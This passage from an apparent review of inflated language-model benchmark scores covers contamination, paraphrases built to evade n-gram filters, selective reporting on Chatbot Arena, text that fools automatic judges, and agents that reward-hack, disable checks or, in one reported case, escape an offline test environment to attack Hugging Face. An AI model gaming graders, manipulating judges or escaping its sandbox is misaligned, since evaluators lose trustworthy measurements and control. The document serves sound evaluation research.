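Test questions can also leak when an evaluator tests a commercial model, because every question goes to the company's servers. If the company trains on users' prompts, even a private test can end up in the training data without anyone intending to cheat. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had to send unpublished questions to several companies. They believed that companies typically do not train on such prompts, but held back a few finished questions in case they were wrong.

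Developers can also contaminate training data deliberately through the same routes. A developer who wants a higher score can fine-tune a model on test questions reworded to get past filters, and an outsider would struggle to tell this from accidental contamination.

### A second set of grade-school problems

The Zhang study measured the effect on scores as the ImageNet study did, by writing new items to match an old test. The old test was GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems, about 1,320 of them for testing. The new one, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

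Human writers, working without language models, looked at three GSM8K examples and wrote new problems that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The team then dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since language models do worse with large numbers.

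GSM1k closely matched GSM8K. When people were paid to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set of five, with the other four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes finished an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two older language models that had not trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

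In the final version of the paper, the worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. An early version reported drops of up to 13 points, a figure that Al-Lawati and colleagues still repeat. For a model that gets 80% of both sets right, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 3 points at 95% confidence, so the largest drops are unlikely to be due to chance, though many of the small ones could be. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

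Zhang and colleagues also investigated whether contamination had caused the drops. Models usually assign higher probability to text they have trained on, so the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it using a second model that graded its reasoning, which may have indirectly exposed it to GSM8K solutions. Developers of other models may have trained them on similar problems or picked the version with the best GSM8K score. The 8 points are therefore an upper estimate of the effect of contamination alone on these models.

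Even the models whose scores dropped could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues think the best models lost so little because they had learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had trained on the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

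These models are now out of date, and results from 2025 are harder to reconcile. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on GSM8K questions and slightly altered versions of them. Google's small Gemma 2 2B made logical errors on 6% more of the altered questions, while the gap was about 1% for GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Two other small models did better on the altered questions. By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B shows little sign of contamination. Yet *DCR* (2025), which presents a method for estimating contamination, gives the same model a contamination level of 36.1% on GSM8K and adjusts its accuracy down to 38.0%. Both results could hold if the model trained on many of the questions but could have solved most of them anyway. In that case, the adjustment is too large, and the altered questions are a better guide to the model's ability.

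### Why filters miss reworded questions

Developers usually look for contamination by checking for n-gram overlap. They list every run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens in each test item and flag any training document that contains one of those runs. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3 and matches of 50 characters for GPT-4. The method is fast and catches exact copies, but it also raises false alarms, for instance when two unrelated algebra questions offer the same answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

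A paraphrased test question easily gets past a filter that searches for runs of ten matching words. One GSM8K question begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and a reworded version by Yang and colleagues begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the solution are identical, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row.

To see how much a model could gain from such questions, Yang and colleagues had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each test item, ran the overlap check, and repeated this until the check found no match. They then fine-tuned open models from Meta on the reworded items and gave them the original test. These are the scores of the versions with 13 billion parameters:

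| Test | Training items | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Reworded in English | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| MMLU | Translated into Chinese | 54.8 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | Reworded in English | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | Rewritten in Python | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval | Translated into C | 36.0 | 48.2 |

A much smaller model trained on disguised test questions scored higher on HumanEval than GPT-4, then the best model available, which scored 67.0. Training on translated MMLU questions raised scores nearly as much as training on the English ones, which suggests that the models had stored the content of the answers as well as the wording. But this experiment was a worst case, because the models went through the MMLU test questions 16 times, whereas in a real training set the questions are mixed with other text. The experiment measures how far a score can rise without the filter detecting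 the test questions, but gives little evidence of how far published scores have risen.

Yang and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. A program first converts every text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and finds the training items closest to each test question. A strong language model then judges whether any of those items rewords the question. Yang's team used this method to find the HumanEval variants in public training sets. The method requires access to the training data, and Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that any filtering misses more as training sets grow to trillions of tokens.

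### Reworded GPQA questions in an open model

In 2026, outsiders found reworded test questions in the training data of Soofi S, a German and English language model. A publicly funded German consortium had released the model in July with an unusually full account of its training data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S initially scored 9.6 points higher than an Nvidia model with the same architecture on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. One of the published datasets was then found to contain reworded GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German, including some from GPQA Diamond.

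The consortium's revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), confirms the finding and explains the cause. The developers had meant to include paraphrased practice questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training split, but the hosting site Hugging Face labels its single file of questions "train" by default, and the consortium's software selected files by label. The same error let in test items from three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GPQA* includes a request not to post the questions online, to keep them out of training data, but the software could select the file without anyone reading the card.

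The developers had tracked benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing wrong. Over the stage that included the reworded questions, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 correct answers on a test of 198 questions. Over the same stage, the HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points and the score on MMLU's science and mathematics questions by 9.0, so an 11-point gain looked normal. Someone would have to repeat that stage of training without the GPQA items to find out how many of those 22 extra correct answers were due to the leak.

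The consortium expressed regret, withdrew its GPQA scores, published a corrected dataset and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. Droste and colleagues report that the other rankings did not change. According to The Decoder, members of the project also argued that the incident vindicated their openness, because outsiders could find the error only by inspecting the data. This is a fair point, since a company with the same faulty software and secret training data would probably still be advertising the score. The consortium's other defence, that a check on withheld test data confirmed its results, is weaker because the company that ran the check is a member of the consortium.

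To prevent a repeat, the developers now accept only files on a list of verified training splits, which addresses the cause of the error. They also screen the final data for n-gram overlap with their tests, but this screen might well have missed these questions, since they were paraphrased and half the contamination was in German.

### Detection without the training data

Most outsiders can't inspect a model's training data, but a canary string can help them detect test questions in it. A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in each of its files. Nobody would write the sequence by chance, so developers can search their training data for it and delete every document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on a document containing it. Both uses fail when someone copies the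 questions without the string, and paraphrases and translations rarely include it. Filtering also depends on developers choosing to do it.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test that needs no cooperation from the developer beyond access to the model's probabilities. It relies on the order of the questions. If a benchmark's items have no natural order, a model that has never trained on the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. A model that trained on the file may have memorised which question follows which. The simplest version of the test shuffles all the questions many times and counts how often a shuffled order is more probable than the published one. If the published order beats all of 99 shuffles, the p-value, which is the chance of a result this extreme without contamination,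 is 1 in 100. To reach very small p-values in this way takes an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues recommend a version that works in blocks:

1. Divide the test set, in its published order, into blocks $S_1, \dots, S_r$ of neighbouring items.
2. Compute the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each block as published.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
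4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order:

$$s_i = \log p(S_i) - \operatorname*{mean}_{\pi}\,\log p(\pi(S_i))$$

where $\pi$ runs over the random shuffles.

5. Average the $s_i$ over all blocks, and use a standard t-test to check whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain.

To try out the order test, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of text. They inserted ten test sets of up to about 1,000 items into the text, each between one and 100 times. The order test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of pervasive contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, reports the opposite for other test sets. At a strict significance threshold of 1 in 1,000, the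 order test flagged four multilingual datasets in fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

A positive result from the order test is strong evidence of exposure, because the chance of a false alarm is known. That chance is no longer known if the published order is meaningful, for example when questions on the same passage are grouped together, since any model would assign that order a higher probability. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the test misses paraphrases that appear in a different order, single questions scattered over the web, and files shuffled before training. The test also can't be run on a commercial model whose owner does not reveal probabilities. It detects only exposure and doesn't estimate how much the score rose as a result.

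Comparing scores can reveal contamination even when the training data contains only paraphrases of the test questions, as long as the paraphrases raise the score. *ConStat* (2024) looks for models whose performance on a benchmark is inconsistent with their performance on comparable questions, and reports significant results on GSM8K for several small open models. The drawback, as with GSM1k, is that heavy practice on similar questions produces the same gap.

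### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Another approach is to question the model. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, then the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI had selected the tasks in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 from the original SWE-bench.

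OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. One is that many tasks are faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required details that the problem report never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for behaviour that the report did not describe. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were therefore faulty. A model that solved all 418 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%.

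The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify, but GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that the parameter was added to the software around version 4.1. To look for more such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Because GPT-5 could see the official fix, another model checked that it had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix from a snippet of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

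The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix will pass a test that requires an unstated function name, while a programmer who understands the problem perfectly will still fail it. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had trained on, but does not say how much this raised their scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have a strategic motive for retiring it, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. But OpenAI's evidence also implicated its own model, and anyone can compare the quoted answers with the public fixes.

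OpenAI advised developers to protect published test sets with passwords and to filter training data strictly by canary string. It also recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that this recommendation lasted five months. OpenAI retracted it in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Leakage was not part of the stated reason. But memorisation persists. Ganhotra quotes OpenAI's April 2026 launch notes for GPT-5.5, in which the company warned of "evidence of memorization" alongside the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic wrote in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

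### One question among trillions of tokens

Soofi S trained on about 27 trillion tokens, and a test question seen once among so many may not affect a score. Some evidence supports this. The developers of the Llemma mathematics models found a very small number of GSM8K problems in the training data, which they published, yet the models showed almost no drop on GSM1k. The order test reliably detected a test set only after it had appeared ten times, although a model could forget the order of the questions and still remember the answers.

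Al-Lawati and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that even a small fraction of contaminated text can compromise results because larger models memorise more text word for word. OpenAI drew test answers out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which is direct evidence that very large models retain some test material. Popular test items also probably appear more than once in the training data. An open-source bug fix exists in the project's history, in other people's copies of the project and in discussions of the change, so its share of the training data is a poor guide to how often the model encountered it.

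The timing of a leak may matter too. The reworded questions in Soofi S came from a dataset that made up only about 0.05% of one stage of training, but the developers had reserved this late stage for their best material because they expected it to have the most effect there. The run passed through that material only slightly more than once. If the leak caused much of the rise on GPQA Diamond, a few appearances are enough to raise scores, but the results are equally consistent with ordinary improvement.

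Recall also raises a score only on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. That would explain why the weaker models lost points on GSM1k while the strongest, which could do grade-school arithmetic anyway, did not. On SWE-bench Verified, memory helped most on tasks that nobody could be expected to solve from the description. Memory can help the best models more on benchmarks they find hard, so their results on GSM1k are weak evidence that memory hasn't inflated their scores on harder tests.

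## Selective reporting and tuning to a leaderboard

A developer can publish an inflated score without training on any test questions, by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. This differs from adaptive overfitting because no score has to influence the design of the next version. Choosing the best of several noisy scores is enough to inflate the reported result.

### The best of N scores

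Suppose a developer has $N$ versions of a model that are all equally good, with true score $\mu$. Each test adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer publishes only the highest score, its expected value is

$$\mu + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ has the same meaning as in the boosting attack. The formula comes from counting the ways to win. Any of the $N$ versions can come first, and one with an error of $z$ standard deviations does so only if the other $N-1$ errors are all smaller, which has probability $\Phi(z)^{N-1}$.

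Numerical integration gives $c_2 = 0.56$, $c_{10} = 1.54$, $c_{27} = 2.00$ and $c_{50} = 2.25$. The best of ten equally good versions therefore scores about $1.5\sigma$ too high, and the best of 27 about $2\sigma$ too high. Most of this inflation comes from the first few versions.

Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer also tends to pick a better model. If the true scores are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the winner's score lies on average $c_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ above the average version. That lead divides in proportion to the two variances, and the part due to luck is

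$$c_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

which is never more than $c_N\sigma$. The rest is real quality.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site has no answer key to leak, and new prompts arrive every day.

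A simple win rate would flatter models that had faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

A computer finds the strengths $\pi_i$ that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them to a chess-style scale, $R_i = 400\log_{10}\pi_i$ plus a constant. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them, and a model rated 17 points above should win 52.4%.

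A rating becomes less noisy as a model collects more votes. Against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already known, a model's share of $n$ votes has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Each percentage point of that share is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating's standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $347/\sqrt{n}$, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. With $\sigma = 11$, publishing only the highest-rated of ten equally strong versions adds 17 points on average, and publishing the highest-rated of 27 adds 22.

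### Private testing before Llama 4

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on data from 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also sampled live battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Twenty-seven said Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models, and ten said Google. Arena told developers the scores of their private versions but published only those of models they released. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and Meta's was probably unusually high because of the coming launch.

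Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names to see how much a developer could gain. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points each. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error $\sigma$ of about 11, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore unremarkable, but a developer who could publish either score would publish 1069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, and some of it probably reflects a real difference in quality.

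Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from twenty, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. The size of the gain depends mainly on how much the simulated versions vary.

Taking part in battles also gives a company data, because the prompts pass through its servers. The study estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Old prompts help a company prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts submitted in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

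The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and used GPT-4o to choose the better answer.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
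| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Arena. The gain did not extend to exam questions, but the Arena data may also have made the model better at ordinary conversation, which MMLU does not test. The experiment also does not show that any company trained on its Arena data, though the researchers think it likely.

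They also found that Arena had almost stopped sampling 205 models, while its public list of retired models named only 47. Retiring models can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking if the prompts change afterwards. On Arena, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in under two years. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through a shift in tasks changed the final order.

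Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the study began when they noticed that one of those models was appearing in few battles. The paper discloses this. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the argument, but it does not affect the arithmetic of picking the best score.

### Arena's reply

Arena responded with a list of what it considered factual errors. Its strongest objection is that the 100-point gain came from an arbitrary choice of variance in the simulation. Arena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which vanishes as new votes come in. This estimate is reasonable, since the formula above gives about 14 points for the same case. But with 27 equally good versions and only 1,000 votes each, the expected boost is about 22 points, twice Arena's estimate.

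Arena also said that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error and so did not really differ. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the best score exploits random variation between equal models. Arena's argument that private testing helps companies find their best model applies to the part of the gain that comes from real quality.

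On fairness, LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It said that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, counting vision models, which was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism, but equal access still helps companies with many versions to submit, and Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

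The disagreement over open models' share of the data is largely about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. With models that have downloadable weights included, the paper's own estimates add up to 38.6%.

Finally, Arena rightly pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the training experiment does not measure a gain in human votes. Arena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience.

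### The rules in force now

Arena, then called LMArena, changed its rules soon after the dispute. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, a score was "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score is now "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, however many versions the developer tested. Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

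Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow a developer to test several private versions of a model, see the results and withdraw any version. Arena also gives the developer conversation data from these tests to help improve the models. But once Arena starts testing a public model, neither side can stop the process, Arena will publish the score, and the model must remain accessible for at least 30 days. A developer that first releases a model through Arena's own site must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release publicly. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* of April 30, 2026 already set these conditions and also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The current rules no longer mention that option.

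Arena now publishes a list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often. But it does not require developers to publish their private scores or even the number of versions they tested.

New votes can remove the luck from a winner's score if Arena discards the votes the developer used to choose that winner. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each and picks the one with the highest score, which includes an expected 17 points of luck. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, about 6 of those points remain, and if it counts only the new votes, none remain. Arena's rules don't specify which it does. It has discarded old votes at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast from July 1 onwards.

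### Llama 4 Maverick

Private versions may differ in quality, and some may not be meant for release. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement, advertised an "experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on the leaderboard. Meta also invited readers to download Maverick in the announcement, but the downloadable model was a different version.

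According to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that Meta's chart labeled the tested version "optimized for conversationality". Lambert found the tested version's style juvenile and full of emojis, but thought the public version was quite smart.

Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised stricter rules. The public version ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, although neighbouring models had similar scores. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the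 rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour, from an unverified anonymous forum post, that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to hasty installation by hosting services. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun also said that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so his account may be second-hand. It is consistent with what Meta had disclosed about the Arena version, but it is not evidence that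 Meta trained on test sets.

More votes would have made the 1417 score more precise, but it would still have been the score of a model that people could not download.

### Answers that fool an automatic judge

Human votes take time to collect, so developers often use benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) puts the cost of testing one model at about $10 for AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, and about $20 for Arena-Hard (called ArenaHard in the training experiment).

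In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and co-authors showed that a program with no ability at all could achieve high win rates against real models on two such benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. Their "null model" returned the same non-answer to every question. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge failed to identify which answers it was supposed to compare. A human voter would have rejected the text at once, as would anyone who read a few of the outputs. The result shows that a program can score highly without any ability, but it is not evidence that developers have used the trick.

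Later work found that much simpler texts could fool judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. An answer containing only the words "Thought process:" fooled large open models from Meta and Alibaba in 60 to 90% of cases. The researchers also trained judges that resisted these attacks far better, so the weakness can be at least partly fixed. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that existing judges remained vulnerable to attack and that their resistance varied substantially with the wording of their instructions.

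Researchers were still using AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard as points of comparison in November 2025. They often report a "style-controlled" score for Arena-Hard, which adjusts statistically for features such as length and formatting. This reduces the reward for long, neatly formatted answers, but it was not designed to stop text that impersonates the judge's instructions. In October 2026, Arena itself also began using an automatic judge for one of the scores on its agent leaderboard, to decide whether a failed command was the model's own mistake.

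### Test settings that change the score

A researcher who would never hide a bad result can still inflate a score by choosing how to run the test. They can vary the wording of the prompt, the amount of randomness in the model's answers, the number of attempts allowed, and the software that lets an agent use tools. Five prompts, three sampling settings and two pieces of agent software make 30 combinations. If all 30 are equally good and chance shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will look about 2 points better than it is. The researcher may think of trying these combinations as getting the system to work properly, and often that is partly true.

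The choice of benchmarks can also change which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks whose average gives the overall score. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different versions of the top three. Many of the models were variations on one design, so their scores were probably close, and small differences can easily change the order of such models. But new methods often compete against models with similarly close scores, so a researcher who tests on four tasks may not know that another four would have produced a different winner.

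Dehghani and colleagues think the risk is greatest in fields without agreed benchmarks, such as recommender systems. Researchers there have more freedom to choose datasets and test procedures, and can unintentionally fit the benchmark to the model.

Comparison tables can also mislead through their baselines, the older or rival systems that a new one is compared with. Developers know their own system well and may spend weeks adjusting it, then run the rival with default settings or copy its score from elsewhere. Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* reports that Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the difference to OpenAI's test set-up, which he thinks might be defensible in itself but makes comparison with other systems meaningless.

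Four model launches in the same week of September 2026 show how confusing reported scores can be. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) collected the models' scores on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark for agents: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores did not come from one experiment, although they look like a ranking with Meta in first place. Google and Meta had taken their rivals' scores from a public leaderboard. On other benchmarks, OpenAI's table repeated whole rows of figures from Anthropic's table.

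Scores for the same model also disagreed. Anthropic's older model Opus 5 got 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in the tables from Anthropic and Google, and 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench the figures differed by much more:

| Model | Score in Anthropic's table | Score in Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 scores higher in both tables, which is consistent with Hardt's view that rankings hold even under changes that make the scores unreliable. But a reader who compared Opus 5's score from one table with GPT-5.6 Sol's from the other could make either model appear to win by a wide margin, depending on which table they used for each.

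Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, the tools, the budgets or the scoring, and points out that the software around an agent can matter a great deal. One such program, SWE-agent, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without any change to the model. A gap of one or two points between companies on DeepSWE is therefore weak evidence about the models. Marie does not object to copying a rival's published score if the table names the source and the test conditions match.

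### Rules that would remove each effect

Some of these effects would disappear if developers disclosed more, while others need a rule about how to run the test.

| Cause of inflation | Rule that would remove it |
|---|---|
| Best of several private versions | Publish every version's score, or count only votes cast after the developer has chosen |
| A special version for the leaderboard | List only the released model, with the same weights and system prompt |
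| Unequal access to test prompts | Give every developer the same prompts at the same time |
| Answers that manipulate a judge | Publish all the answers, and check that a constant answer scores near zero |
| Best prompt, sampling setting or agent software | Fix the settings before the test, or publish every combination tried and its score |
| Weak or mismatched baselines | Rerun every system under the same conditions, and mark any copied score |
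| Favourable choice of benchmarks | Name the benchmarks in advance and publish all the results |

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to adopt the strict form of the first of these rules, under which no score can be withdrawn after submission, and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Even disclosing just the number of versions would be useful. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27, with $\sigma = 11$, could calculate that luck would be expected to add no more than 22 points. With all 27 scores, the reader could also estimate how much the versions really differed and make a smaller, more accurate correction.

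Disclosure does less to prevent tuning to voters' tastes. A company could release exactly the model it tested, publish every score and share all its Arena data, and still have trained the model to be charming at the expense of accuracy. Its high rating would be a correct measure of visitors' preferences, but an evaluator would need a different test to find out whether its answers were also more accurate.

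## Agents that pass by exploiting the test

A model can inflate its own score during a test, even if its developer publishes every result and never tunes it to a leaderboard. This became a practical problem when evaluators began testing agents, which are AI models that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or browsing the web. An agent asked to repair a program can look up somebody else's repair or tamper with the file that checks its work, while a model answering a multiple-choice question can only choose an answer.

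This can happen without the developers intending it. They train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. If using a loophole in a training task earns the reward, the model learns to use loopholes, a problem known as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exploited them, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

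### Finding the answer and satisfying the scorer

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for NIST, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as taking advantage of "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" to pass in a way that makes the measurement invalid. A model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it did anything wrong because, NIST explains, only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a score. In one NIST benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but some passed by overloading the server until it crashed. They may have misread the task, but their passes are not evidence that they could exploit the weakness.

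Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer during the test, for instance by reading a published walkthrough or a later version of the program that contains the fix. This differs from training data contamination, in which the answer appears in the data the model was trained on. In "grader gaming", the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, for instance by disabling the checks its code would fail.

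*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a security benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline test environment and attacked the hosting site Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### Twenty-two models on 23 security tasks

The security company Dreadnode measured how much cheating can add to scores on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles from past competitions. Each puzzle hides a secret string called a flag behind a security weakness, and the agent passes by submitting the flag. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 puzzles of medium difficulty. All the agents had the same tools, including web search, and up to 30 minutes per puzzle.

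Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions. The baseline did not mention cheating. The standard version told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution online or in the test software. The severe version listed the forbidden actions, warned that the test was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

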